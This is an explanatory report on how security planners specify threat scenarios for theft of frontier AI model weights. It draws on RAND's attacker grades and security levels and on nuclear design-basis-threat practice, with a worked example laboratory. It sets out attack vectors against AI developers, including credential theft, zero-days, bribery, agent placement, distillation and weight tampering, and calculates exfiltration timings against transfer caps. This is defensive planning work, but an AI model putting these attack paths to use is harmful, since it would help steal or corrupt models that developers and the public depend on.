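# How Threat Scenarios for Frontier AI Model Weights Are Specified

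## What a threat scenario for model weights specifies

A threat scenario for model weights is a written account of one way somebody could steal, corrupt or destroy the numbers an AI model learned in training. Security planners write these scenarios before buying equipment or setting staff rules, because the protection a developer needs depends on who might attack, what the attacker can already reach and how much time they have.

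### The file, and why a copy is enough

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* puts their count in the billions. To answer a customer's question, a server runs the text through a long series of calculations with these numbers. At one byte per number, a trillion weights take up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A developer pays for computing power, data and research to produce the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls them "the end-product of that entire investment" and warns that a rival country could erase years of technological advantage by stealing them.

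*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, states that a thief with a frontier model's weights can run the model at once, and train it further for new purposes, without doing any research. An earlier RAND study, quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), stated more cautiously that the weights let a thief use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost in some cases, though not all. The thief does not get any tools the developer built around the model, and still needs chips with enough memory, software that fits the model's design and people who can run both, which a government or a large company can easily afford.

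Most of the owner's safeguards also don't carry over to a stolen copy. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can screen requests, monitor accounts and ban those that misuse the model, but it can't do this for a copy on somebody else's machine. The model's trained refusals are part of the weights, so they are copied too, but the new holder can remove them with further training. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on models whose weights anyone can download are "effectively meaningless". The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes stolen weights with openly released ones for this reason, and adds that stolen weights may lack even the precautions developers take before an open release.

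A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, and anyone who later seizes a copy cannot show that it was the only one. The owner also cannot disable a stolen copy, whereas stolen credentials can be revoked. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported that the cloud platform Northflank, after a breach in October 2026, told customers to revoke and replace every credential they kept there. Stolen weights lose value as newer models overtake them, but they keep working, so most of the protection has to act before the file has left.

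### Targets close to the weights

Developers also guard algorithmic insights, RAND's term for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights are very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Insights are also harder to contain than weights. A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, and the size of the file slows a thief down. Insights are spread across code, documents, chat channels and researchers' heads, and some of the best ones are short. Participants in the RAND workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the basis of today's language models, could leak in a casual conversation at a party.

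In October 2026, the US Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. If the charge holds, the recorder could have picked up an insight from a conversation, but it could not have copied a terabyte of weights.

Weights and training methods also suit different attackers. Stolen weights immediately give an attacker one working model, while a stolen training method can improve every model the attacker builds, if they have the chips, data and engineers to build any. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore let a developer set separate protection levels for the two, such as the fourth of RAND's five levels for weights and the second for training methods. The separation is limited because anyone who obtains the weights can also work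 out some of the methods behind them.

Distillation requires no break-in. A company sends another company's model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The resulting model has different weights but reproduces some of the original's abilities. In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six China-based firms of doing this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported. Securing the storage systems does not prevent distillation, but account checks and usage limits might. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) accordingly treats theft of the file and replication through the query interface as separate problems. The two overlap slightly, because some attacks through the interface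 extract parts of the model itself, using the raw scores behind its answers or unintended signals from the hardware.

Criminals also steal access keys and run models on the victim's account. The security firm Wiz traced one stolen key that somebody used to make about 800,000 calls to Amazon's model service in 30 hours, and Infobae gives the cost of that case and one other as more than $100,000 at list prices. In this kind of theft, the model never leaves its owner's servers, and the owner can revoke the key.

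### From evidence to a scenario

Planning starts with a threat assessment, the collected evidence about who might attack, why, and with what abilities. The planner or a regulator uses it to write a design basis threat, a nuclear security term for the description of the attacker that the protection must withstand. If the assessment covers ten groups, the design basis threat specifies which of them the developer must be able to stop. An attack scenario then describes one specific sequence of actions by an attacker who fits that description, ending in a stated outcome.

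An attack vector is one type of attack method, such as stolen credentials or physical entry, and most scenarios combine several. RAND (2024) sorted 38 vectors into nine categories and estimated how likely each of five grades of attacker would be to succeed with each vector. It estimated that an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs the model, while the most capable states would have a chance above 80 per cent. A developer therefore needs to know the attacker as well as the vectors to decide how much protection is necessary. Controls are the measures a developer uses to make an attack harder, such as requiring a second approval for large file transfers or posting a guard at the door.

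Scenarios written for policymakers can leave out many details. *AI Emergency Preparedness* opens its scenario on stolen weights with a state that wants to be a global superpower and steals the weights of a very powerful model from a US developer. This specifies the asset, the attacker and the intent, which is enough to start a discussion about emergency planning. An engineer choosing controls also needs to know the attacker's starting access, means, path and time, and exactly what counts as a loss.

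The type of loss needs to be specified carefully because a file can be compromised in more than one way. Security engineers speak of confidentiality when only authorised people can read the data, integrity when nobody has altered it without authority, and availability when its owner can use it whenever they need to. Unauthorised copying of the weights breaks confidentiality but leaves the other two intact. Researchers at the security firm Eclypsium breached integrity by remotely tampering with the weights in a running system, after which the model told a user with chest pain to stay at home (Scripps News, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*). Deleting every copy would break availability.

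### An example laboratory

The table fills in one scenario for an invented laboratory. The laboratory has one set of weights, 1 terabyte in size, and keeps three stored copies. Fifty people can read them. The laboratory also runs servers that load the weights into memory to answer customers.

| Part | What the planner decides | Entry for the example laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | What needs protecting | The complete weights, in any of the three stored copies |
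| Attacker | Who attacks, with what skill and backing | A criminal group of about ten experienced intruders, with no state behind it |
| Intent | What the attacker wants | To sell a working copy |
| Starting access | What the attacker can reach on the first day | The public internet and an ordinary customer account |
| Means | Which methods and resources the attacker has | Stolen credentials and publicly known software flaws; no physical entry, no help from staff |
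| Path | The sequence of steps | Take over the account of one of the 50 readers, reach the storage systems from there, send the file out over the network |
| Time available | How long the attacker has before the defenders remove them | 30 days |
| Loss | The end state that counts as failure | A usable copy on a machine outside the laboratory's control |

In this scenario, the laboratory needs sign-in methods that a stolen password cannot defeat, and it needs to repair known software flaws quickly. It can also slow the theft by capping outgoing data, because the file is so large. To send 1,000 gigabytes in 30 days, the group has to move about 33 gigabytes a day. If the laboratory caps outgoing data from its storage systems at 10 gigabytes a day, the transfer takes 100 days, or 50 if the group accepts a less precise copy with each number rounded to half its length.

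The cap has to cover the three copies together. If each had its own allowance of 10 gigabytes a day, an intruder who reached all three could send out 30 gigabytes a day and finish sending the coarser copy in under 17 days. The cap also doesn't suit the servers that answer customers, because ten million answers a day at 6 kilobytes each come to 60 gigabytes of legitimate traffic. Those servers need their own scenario and controls.

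If only the starting access changes, the same group might begin with a working account and laptop that belong to one of the 50 readers. Defenses that keep outsiders out of that account no longer help, because the group is already in it. The cap still helps, but only if no single reader can lift it, and somebody must be able to lift it when the laboratory sets up a new server. The requirements therefore shift to limiting and monitoring what valid accounts can do. Two people should have to approve any large transfer, and an alarm should sound when a valid account reads the file at an unusual time or in an unusual amount. The laboratory should also ask whether all 50 people need to read the file, since most of them could send work to a service that runs the model and returns only the results.

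Suppose instead that the intruders have the same skill as before and the starting access given in the table, but can stay hidden for a year. At 10 gigabytes a day they can send 3,650 gigabytes, enough for three full copies. To keep even the coarser copy from getting out, the laboratory would have to lower the cap to less than 1.4 gigabytes a day or get much better at finding intruders early.

### What is publicly known about stolen weights

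Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No confirmed theft from a frontier developer appears to have become public since, but a case at a hosting company comes close.

Fireworks AI runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that intruders had used its internal credentials to reach customers' secrets, and its first notice reported no evidence of access to models. On 23 October, attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines, and by the next day they had reached those machines and run an unauthorised job, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. On 9 November the company updated its notice to report that, for a small number of customers, the data the intruders had reached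 included unfinished model weights, according to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, written for the Chinese outlet DoNews. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, refers instead to "partially created" models.

This case is weaker evidence than a confirmed theft of a frontier model. The weights were incomplete and belonged to customers of a hosting platform, and the accounts show more clearly that the attackers accessed them than that they took a usable copy. 杨 describes the attackers as criminals who wanted access tokens to resell, so the weights may not have been their target. The case is still useful to planners because people who came for something else reached the weights, and in the second breach they got in through a supplier.

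It is also a reason to read the older finding carefully. A company that was already investigating took a month to go from a notice reporting no sign of access to models to one that listed model weights. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft can go unnoticed, and a victim who does notice may choose not to disclose it. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore poor evidence that nobody has stolen frontier weights, though it is no evidence that somebody has. It also leaves planners without a usable frequency, so they have to judge likelihood from what attackers have done to comparable targets and what experts believe those attackers could do.

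## How nuclear security defines the threat it must withstand

The idea of a design basis threat comes from nuclear security, where governments decide which attackers a power station or fuel plant must be able to stop. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes a method for making that decision in *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, whose current edition dates from 2021. The guidance is not legally binding, and it covers both physical and computer attacks.

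### From threat information to a design basis threat

Defining the threat starts with a national threat assessment. Officials collect reports from intelligence services, police, customs, the armed forces, site operators and public sources, and judge how trustworthy and technically competent each source is. They consider attacks on other kinds of infrastructure as well. They also consider abilities that attackers could plausibly have but haven't yet shown, because a system designed only for known threats may fail against a new one. The IAEA lists twenty attributes to consider for each attacker, including motive, funding, group size, computer skills, knowledge of the site and willingness to die. Officials do not write attack scenarios at this stage.

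Officials then screen the list of attackers by identifying the targets whose theft or sabotage would have unacceptable radiological consequences and dropping any attacker who lacks the ability to cause them. They must not count existing defenses when judging that ability. If the planner at the example laboratory removed the criminal group because hardware sign-in keys would keep it out, a later manager who found no such group in the design basis threat could withdraw the keys as unnecessary. Officials may also drop an attacker who seems to have no reason to attack, but the IAEA advises caution if that attacker is highly capable. They record the reason for every exclusion so they can reconsider it when new information arrives.

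Next, officials sort the remaining attackers into types, such as terrorists or criminals, and give each type a set of attributes that could realistically occur together. They should not combine the worst features of every group. An attacker with a state's hacking tools, a terrorist's willingness to die and a criminal gang's paid insider would be very expensive to defend against and might not exist.

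Officials can then adjust the assumed capabilities on policy grounds, raising them to allow for poor data or for attackers who improve over time, or lowering them if protection would cost society more than it is worth. They adapt the result to the location, design and working practices of particular facilities, consult the other authorities and the operators, and issue it. The finished document is therefore partly a political decision, and if it omits an attacker, that doesn't show that an attack by them is unlikely.

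The state also has to set a ceiling on attacker capability, above which it takes over the main responsibility for stopping the attacker. The operator may still help to resist the attack or limit the damage. Threats above the ceiling are "beyond the design basis", and the state must plan for them even though they are left out of the operator's document.

The IAEA's model design basis threat is a blank table with one column for armed attackers and one for unarmed attackers. Some of its rows appear below, filled in for the criminal group in the example laboratory's scenario.

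| Line in the IAEA's model | Choices offered | Entry for the example laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, sabotage | Yes or no for each | Theft yes, sabotage no |
| Number of attackers | A number | About ten |
| Insider support | Active or passive, violent or non-violent | None |
| Tactics | Stealth, force or both | Stealth |
| Software tools | Standard tools, malware, tools the attacker develops | Standard tools and existing malware |
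| Influence over the supply chain | Yes or no | No |
| Persistence | Long-term or repeated attacks | 30 days inside the network |

A developer would have to add to this form. It covers a minimum quantity of stolen material, but not how fast the attacker can move data out or whether they have the chips to run a stolen model.

### From the threat to scenarios and rules

The IAEA wants attack scenarios to cover all credible combinations of the listed attributes, including insiders who help outsiders and physical attacks that accompany cyber attacks. Each scenario gives the attacker's likely path, how long each barrier delays them and the probability that the defenders detect them.

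With these three things, a planner can estimate whether the defenders would act in time. In the example laboratory, the barrier is the cap of 10 gigabytes a day, which stretches the theft of the coarser 500-gigabyte copy to 50 days. If monitoring has a 5 per cent chance of catching the transfer on any given day and staff need five days to shut it down, they have to catch it in the first 45 days. The chance of that is 1 − 0.95^45, or about 90 per cent. Without the cap, a one-gigabit connection could carry the same copy out in just over an hour, long before staff could stop it. The 90 per cent figure is optimistic because the formula treats each day's chance of detection as independent, whereas an intruder whose traffic looks normal on the first day will probably still look normal on the fortieth.

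The style of regulation determines who writes the scenarios. Under performance-based regulation, the regulator gives the design basis threat to the operator, who works out scenarios with the regulator's cooperation and designs a system to defeat them. The regulator then judges whether the system is good enough. Under prescriptive regulation, the regulator keeps the threat information to itself. It works out the scenarios from a representative threat statement, a simpler document that describes attackers for a whole class of sites, and gives the operator a list of required measures. A state can also combine the two approaches.

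Performance-based regulation fits each site better and gives more assurance, but the regulator and the operator both need more money and expertise. The IAEA recommends that states consider a design basis threat for the most dangerous material and facilities. It suggests also considering one for lesser targets if a highly capable attacker has unknown intentions or if the data are too poor to be sure. AI planners also lack good data.

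Officials then review the assessment and the threat documents, for example every 12 to 18 months. They also review them after a serious incident, a change in the law or a change at a facility that could make an attack more harmful. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to such a facility change is a new model whose theft would do more damage than the theft of its predecessor. Between reviews, a state can use preset alert levels, each with extra measures that operators must put in place immediately.

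### The US rule on theft and sabotage

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had design basis threats in its rules since 1979, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. The rule, 10 CFR 73.1, contains two. The one for radiological sabotage generally applies to power reactors and to fuel plants that hold large quantities of weapons-usable material. The one for theft or diversion generally applies only to those fuel plants.

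As of July 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* section lists the same five elements for sabotage and for theft, in almost identical wording: a violent external assault, which may have inside help; an internal threat; a bomb in a land vehicle; a bomb in a boat; and a cyber attack. The details that matter to a guard commander, such as specific weapons, are in restricted documents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) confirms that this restricted guidance differs between sabotage and theft, but the public rule does not show how differently an operator must prepare for the two.

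Most of the current wording dates from that 2007 amendment, which made a general rule out of orders the Commission had issued after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

| Element | Before 2007 | Since 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Size and grouping of the assault | "Several persons" for sabotage; a "small group" able to form two or more teams for theft | One group, several groups, groups with individuals, or separate individuals |
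| Commitment and knowledge | Well trained and dedicated | Also willing to kill or die, and able to identify the right equipment |
| Inside help for the assault | One knowledgeable individual | Knowledgeable help, with no number given |
| Weapons | "Up to and including" hand-held automatic weapons | "Including" hand-held automatic weapons |
| Internal threat | An individual in any position; for theft, also a conspiracy between individuals | "An internal threat" |
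| Land vehicle bomb | Sabotage only, in a four-wheel drive vehicle | Both threats, in any land vehicle, possibly coordinated with an assault |
| Waterborne bomb | None | Both threats, possibly coordinated with an assault |
| Cyber attack | None | Both threats |

Small differences in this wording change what an operator has to build. The draft amendment said attackers could operate as "one or more teams". Critics objected that the word "or" would let an operator prepare for one team and ignore the possibility of three. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not accept that the phrase was ambiguous. It still replaced the phrase with a requirement to defend against each of the four groupings in the table, so a site that can defeat one large group but not several small ones no longer complies.

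The wording on coordination is less complete. The rule expressly allows for either kind of vehicle bomb to accompany an assault, but lists the cyber attack on its own. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also removed the old clause on conspiracy between insiders from the theft threat. It gave no separate reason for this, though it explained that it had dropped references to a single individual to keep the scope of the internal threat flexible. An operator could therefore still have to deal with several insiders, but this is no longer explicit in the public text.

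### Attackers that operators need not stop

The US rule limits the threat to the largest attack that a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against. This excludes attacks from the air. About 820 of the 919 public comments on the draft supported surrounding reactors with shields of steel beams and cables or a similar barrier. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected the idea, arguing that active defense against aircraft needs military weapons and belongs to the armed forces, and that measures to limit the damage from a crash were sufficient. It had already ordered operators to prepare such measures.

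Some commenters suspected that cost was the real reason for the ceiling. The Commission denied this and noted that US law forbids it to consider economic factors when deciding what level of protection is adequate. The IAEA method has no such restriction, so two governments with the same intelligence could reasonably define different threats.

A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.13, excuses operators from defending against enemies of the United States. The rule dates from 1967, when people feared that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida, and was meant to make clear that private owners were not responsible for stopping attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. Commenters on the 2007 amendment asked whether al-Qaeda counted as such an enemy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that the design basis threat depends on what attackers can do, whatever their identity, nationality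 or sponsor. An attack can therefore be beyond the design basis without coming from an enemy of the United States, and the Commission can raise the design basis threat without necessarily changing the 1967 rule.

### How far the comparison holds for model weights

Nuclear material is hard to carry away. In 2005 the Commission exempted a reactor at the Catawba plant from several theft rules for a test of mixed plutonium and uranium fuel, because each fuel assembly was over 12 feet long, weighed about 1,500 pounds and contained less than 6 per cent plutonium. A thief would have needed a large quantity of this fuel and an elaborate process to extract enough plutonium for a weapon. An inspector could also see that an assembly was missing, and recovering it would undo the theft. Stocktaking and pursuit help an AI developer much less, because a thief copies the weights and leaves the originals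 in place.

Cyber attacks also play a different role in nuclear security than in protecting model weights. The IAEA considers a cyber attack very unlikely to be enough on its own to remove nuclear material, and treats it mainly as a way to weaken alarms, barriers and safety systems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly describes the cyber element of its rule as altering or destroying data and code, denying access, and stopping computers and the equipment they control. It does not list copying data, even under the threat of theft, although copying is how weights would be stolen. A developer that borrowed the American list would have pages of detail on armed assault but only three words on cyber attack, its most likely route of loss.

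Nuclear officials also have more evidence about their attackers than AI planners do. To set the size of the assault force, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission analysed hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years, including the rare very large ones. The result still depended on how attacks were counted. Critics wanted a force comparable to the 19 hijackers of 11 September, but one official US report had counted four separate hijackings, and the FBI had counted a single act by four teams. AI planners who rely on intrusions at other technology companies, as the IAEA method allows, must argue that the same attackers would behave similarly towards an AI laboratory.

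A nuclear regulator defines the threat after consulting intelligence agencies, and an operator cannot choose an easier opponent. AI developers have mostly chosen their own. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, found that several leading laboratories had published security frameworks, but that these were not legally binding and differed in their thresholds and planned controls. A company that pays for its own protection has a reason to assume a weaker attacker, particularly if its competitors do. It also knows less than a government about what foreign intelligence services can do. The American division between a public rule and restricted details could help, by letting a regulator publish the general class of attacker and share the specifics only with developers. However, commenters on the 2007 rule complained that this division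 would let the Commission change the real requirements without public scrutiny.

Nuclear security and AI weight security differ most in how they treat hostile states. American nuclear rules do not make private operators responsible for defending against attacks by foreign militaries, whereas RAND's highest security level for weights is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Holding a software company to a stricter standard than a nuclear power station would be unreasonable for an armed raid by foreign troops, but less so for theft over a network. The Commission limited what operators must defend against partly because private guards cannot lawfully have military weapons, and a company does not need such weapons to encrypt its weights or isolate the servers that hold them. The American design basis threat would also cover a state-backed intruder whose abilities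 fell within its limits.

In nuclear security, the state takes charge of whatever the operator is excused from. AI has no such arrangement. If a developer decides on its own not to defend against the most capable states, that decision doesn't oblige any government to do so instead. When a company's document excludes an attacker from its scope, there may therefore be no one assigned to resist that attacker.

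### The case for a nuclear-style regime

Mitch and colleagues compared US security rules in industries including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity and health care, and interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. They argue that a firm tends to spend too little on security when outsiders would bear most of the harm from a breach. Competition makes this worse, because a laboratory that slows down to secure its systems may fall behind one that does not. An enforced common standard removes part of that disadvantage.

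The strictest of Mitch and colleagues' four options resembles nuclear regulation. Congress would create a body to set standards for high-risk developers, explicitly taking state attackers into account. Government teams would test the defenses by trying to break in, and the regulator could suspend a developer's operations. Mitch and colleagues judge that this option would achieve the most security and impose the heaviest burden. They think it may be warranted if policymakers believe that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Otherwise, they prefer lighter arrangements such as industry certification or voluntary cooperation with government.

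They don't present nuclear regulation as a model to copy, and their evidence would not support doing so. Public data on how well the regulated firms resist attack were too limited to show which kind of regime works best. AI also has little record of security failures that caused wide social harm, so the size of the danger is disputed. Strict rules could shut out smaller companies, or slow American developers while foreign competitors continue.

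A legal mandate also does not guarantee that the rules stay current. Mitch and colleagues cite a review of the federal security programme for chemical plants, which found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than ten years. The programme's legal authority expired in 2023, and the responsible agency can no longer enforce the programme.

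## Levels of attacker capability

AI developers choose which attackers to plan for, so two companies can both promise strong security and mean very different things. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sets out five grades of attacker, 38 methods of attack and five levels of protection, terms that developers and policymakers now use to compare such promises. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security, 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats.

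### Five grades of operation

RAND calls its attacker grades operational capacities and labels them OC1 to OC5. The figures given for each grade are upper limits, and an operation belongs in the lowest grade that covers it.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Starting access and infrastructure | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
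| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure; no access to the target | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million; far less for an insider | Major attack infrastructure and no access, or an insider's access | Leading criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people, including specialists in spying and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | Leading state-backed groups, many intelligence agencies |
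| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

The grades apply to operations, so one attacker can run operations at several grades. A skilled criminal group that sends the same attack to thousands of companies is running an OC1 or OC2 operation, even if it could mount an OC3 operation against a target it cared about. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. A planner who fears a particular state therefore has to judge how highly that state would prioritize the laboratory as a target.

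The budgets cover a single operation and leave out what the attacker already owns. An analyst might estimate that an exploit for taking over a web browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that developed such an exploit years ago can use it again for much less, so the market price of an attack is a poor guide to which states can afford it.

The criminal group in the example laboratory's scenario belongs in OC3, although it has 30 days in the network, less than the several months RAND allows.

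### 38 attack vectors and their chances of success

The table gives an example from each of RAND's nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a software flaw that its maker has not discovered |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A deliberate backdoor in a security product |
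| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the data |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Distillation |
| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that leak from hardware |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromising code that the developer builds into its own |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

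RAND listed an attack vector if it found a real attack that had used the vector, if most of the experts who commented on the vector thought it was new but likely, or if several experts attested to its use in attacks that never became public. RAND left out methods that are unlikely to help with theft, such as poisoning training data, so the list is incomplete for planning against sabotage.

RAND converted the experts' estimates of the chance of success in a single operation into scores from 1 to 5, each covering 20 percentage points. The experts assumed that the target was an average technology company with ordinary security products, which is probably easier to attack than a frontier laboratory. If a vector required defeating a specific defense, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assumed that the company had it. They also had to consider whether the weakness would exist, whether the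 attacker could exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk.

In two rows of the resulting table, the grades compare very differently. A zero-day is a software flaw that neither the software's maker nor the wider security community has found or fixed.

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
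| Bribes and cooperation | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |

The chance of finding a zero-day rises with the attacker's technical skill. A lone professional has some chance, ten professionals probably succeed, and an ordinary state operation almost certainly does. Technical skill helps much less with bribery. A lone professional is no better at it than an amateur, and an intelligence agency is rated no more likely to succeed than a crime syndicate unless the operation is one of its state's top priorities.

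The experts counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained, so neither row gives the chance of losing the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that real campaigns usually chain several vectors. If a theft needs three independent steps, and the attacker gets one try at each with a 70 per cent chance of success, the whole theft has a 34 per cent chance. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If ten OC2 attackers each have an independent 30 per cent chance of finding a useful zero-day, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will. The chance is lower if they all face the same well-built system, because whatever stops one will probably stop the others.

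The scores are rough. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes each score as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a calculated average. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary digital attacks such as zero-days, and about attackers up to OC3. They disagreed much more about bribery and the other human methods, physical and supply chain attacks, and what states can do. The OC4 and OC5 entries for bribery are therefore among the least certain in the table.

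RAND thinks the errors are more likely to understate attackers' capabilities than overstate them. Most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate based only on known cases would miss those attacks.

### From attacker grades to security levels

RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, are numbered to match the attacker grades they should stop. An SL3 system can likely stop OC3 operations, and an SL4 system can likely stop most OC4 operations. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations.

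The feasibility scores help determine which protective measures belong at which level. A measure against a vector goes into the lowest level whose attackers have more than a 20 per cent chance of succeeding with it. Measures against zero-days therefore start at SL2 and measures against bribery at SL3. Getting an agent hired by the company, which RAND calls candidate placement, is beyond OC3 attackers but feasible for OC4, so measures against it start at SL4. By the table's scores, nine vectors are out of reach for the first three grades but feasible for a state, although RAND's text gives the number as eight. The experts then adjusted the lists of measures to allow for those that depend on each other and to add backup layers. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below.

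Each security level is a claim about which attackers will fail to steal the weights, and RAND's list of measures for that level is its estimate of the minimum needed to stop them. A company could adopt every SL3 measure and still lose its weights to a crime syndicate because it configured one badly. RAND offers the lists as information for security teams and states that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

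RAND's approach is closer to prescriptive nuclear regulation, which gives the operator a list of required measures, than to performance-based regulation. RAND chose it because companies that set their own requirements can reach "wildly different conceptions" of good security. It acknowledges that a fixed list can draw attention away from a company's particular needs. For instance, the example laboratory's scenario rules out help from staff, but SL3 includes an insider threat programme. The laboratory would pay for more protection than its scenario requires, though the extra would be useful if the scenario turned out to be wrong.

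### The attacker in the draft SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a developer would need to resist an OC5 operation. It is a draft, version 0.1, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI laboratories, government specialists and data centre companies. The group wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

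The draft by Thiergart and colleagues uses RAND's OC5 attacker, the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with up to $1 billion and state infrastructure. RAND considered only the theft of weights, whereas the draft also covers research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, and the data that goes into and comes out of the models. Thiergart and colleagues want to prevent tampering and disruption as well as copying.

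The draft's main use case is a laboratory that has almost fully automated its AI research. If a model can do the work of AI researchers, it can help build a better model, which can then do the research faster. The developer would earn more from running such a model internally than from selling access to it, and a rival state would have a strong reason to steal the model or stop the developer from using it. The draft uses this scenario to justify planning for attacks as expensive as OC5 operations. A state can run only a few top-priority operations, and it might consider an automated researcher important enough to use one.

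Defenses are also easier to build for a model used mainly by its own developer, because it doesn't need a public connection. Thiergart and colleagues put such a model on a network with no link to the outside. RAND, in contrast, assumed in 2024 that frontier models would usually have to be available online to customers, which limits how far a developer can isolate them.

Thiergart and colleagues support the premise only with forecasts. OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive has said that AI may be only one or two years from building its successor on its own. Both companies benefit if investors believe these forecasts. If the forecasts are wrong, a state might never give the weights its highest priority, and SL4 might be enough. But secure buildings and specialised chips take years to plan and make, so a developer that waits for proof will start too late.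 The first version of the standard therefore focuses on the requirements with the longest lead times.

### Insiders on a scale of resources

RAND grades attackers higher the more people, time, money and infrastructure they have. An insider may have very little of these but already has access. The example laboratory's scenario lists starting access separately from the attacker's resources, but RAND's single scale cannot show the two separately.

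RAND acknowledges that the scale is a simplification. It puts insiders and crime syndicates in the same grade because a company has to invest about as much to stop one as the other. The necessary measures only partly overlap, and the SL3 list contains both sets. This is a sensible way to set a budget, but it makes OC3 hard to read as a description of one attacker, because each score is that of whichever member of the grade is best at that vector. A reader who treated the whole column as a single attacker would plan for ten expert hackers with a senior researcher's access, which is close to the kind of composite attacker the IAEA warns against.

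The grouping also matters at SL2, which covers no insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

The scale is hardest to apply when a state recruits an employee. The table applies RAND's definitions to four attackers who might target the example laboratory.

| Attacker | Resources | Starting access | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | Ten people, $1 million | Public internet | OC3 |
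| Disgruntled employee acting alone | One person, personal savings | Can read the weights | OC3 |
| Intelligence agency working from outside | 100 people, $10 million | Public internet | OC4 |
| Employee recruited by that agency | 100 people, $10 million | Can read the weights | OC4 |

A disgruntled employee and an employee recruited by a state can start with access to the same files. SL3 includes measures against insiders, but an SL3 laboratory does not claim to be able to stop the recruited employee, because that employee is part of a state operation.

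How much the higher grade matters depends on what the agency contributes. If it only pays the employee, the employee still needs a second person to approve a large transfer and is limited by the cap on outgoing data, so SL3 measures might well be enough. If the agency also supplies a tool that exploits an unknown flaw in the approval software, or knows which behaviour sets off the alarms, the same measures could fail. The agency can also wait for a year, which a frightened or angry employee may not manage.

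RAND's feasibility scores suggest that states are not much better than OC3 attackers at winning over existing staff, since bribery has a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success at both OC3 and OC4. States have a clearer advantage in placing their own agent in the company, which RAND gives up to a 20 per cent chance of success at OC3, 40 to 60 per cent at OC4 and over 80 per cent at OC5.

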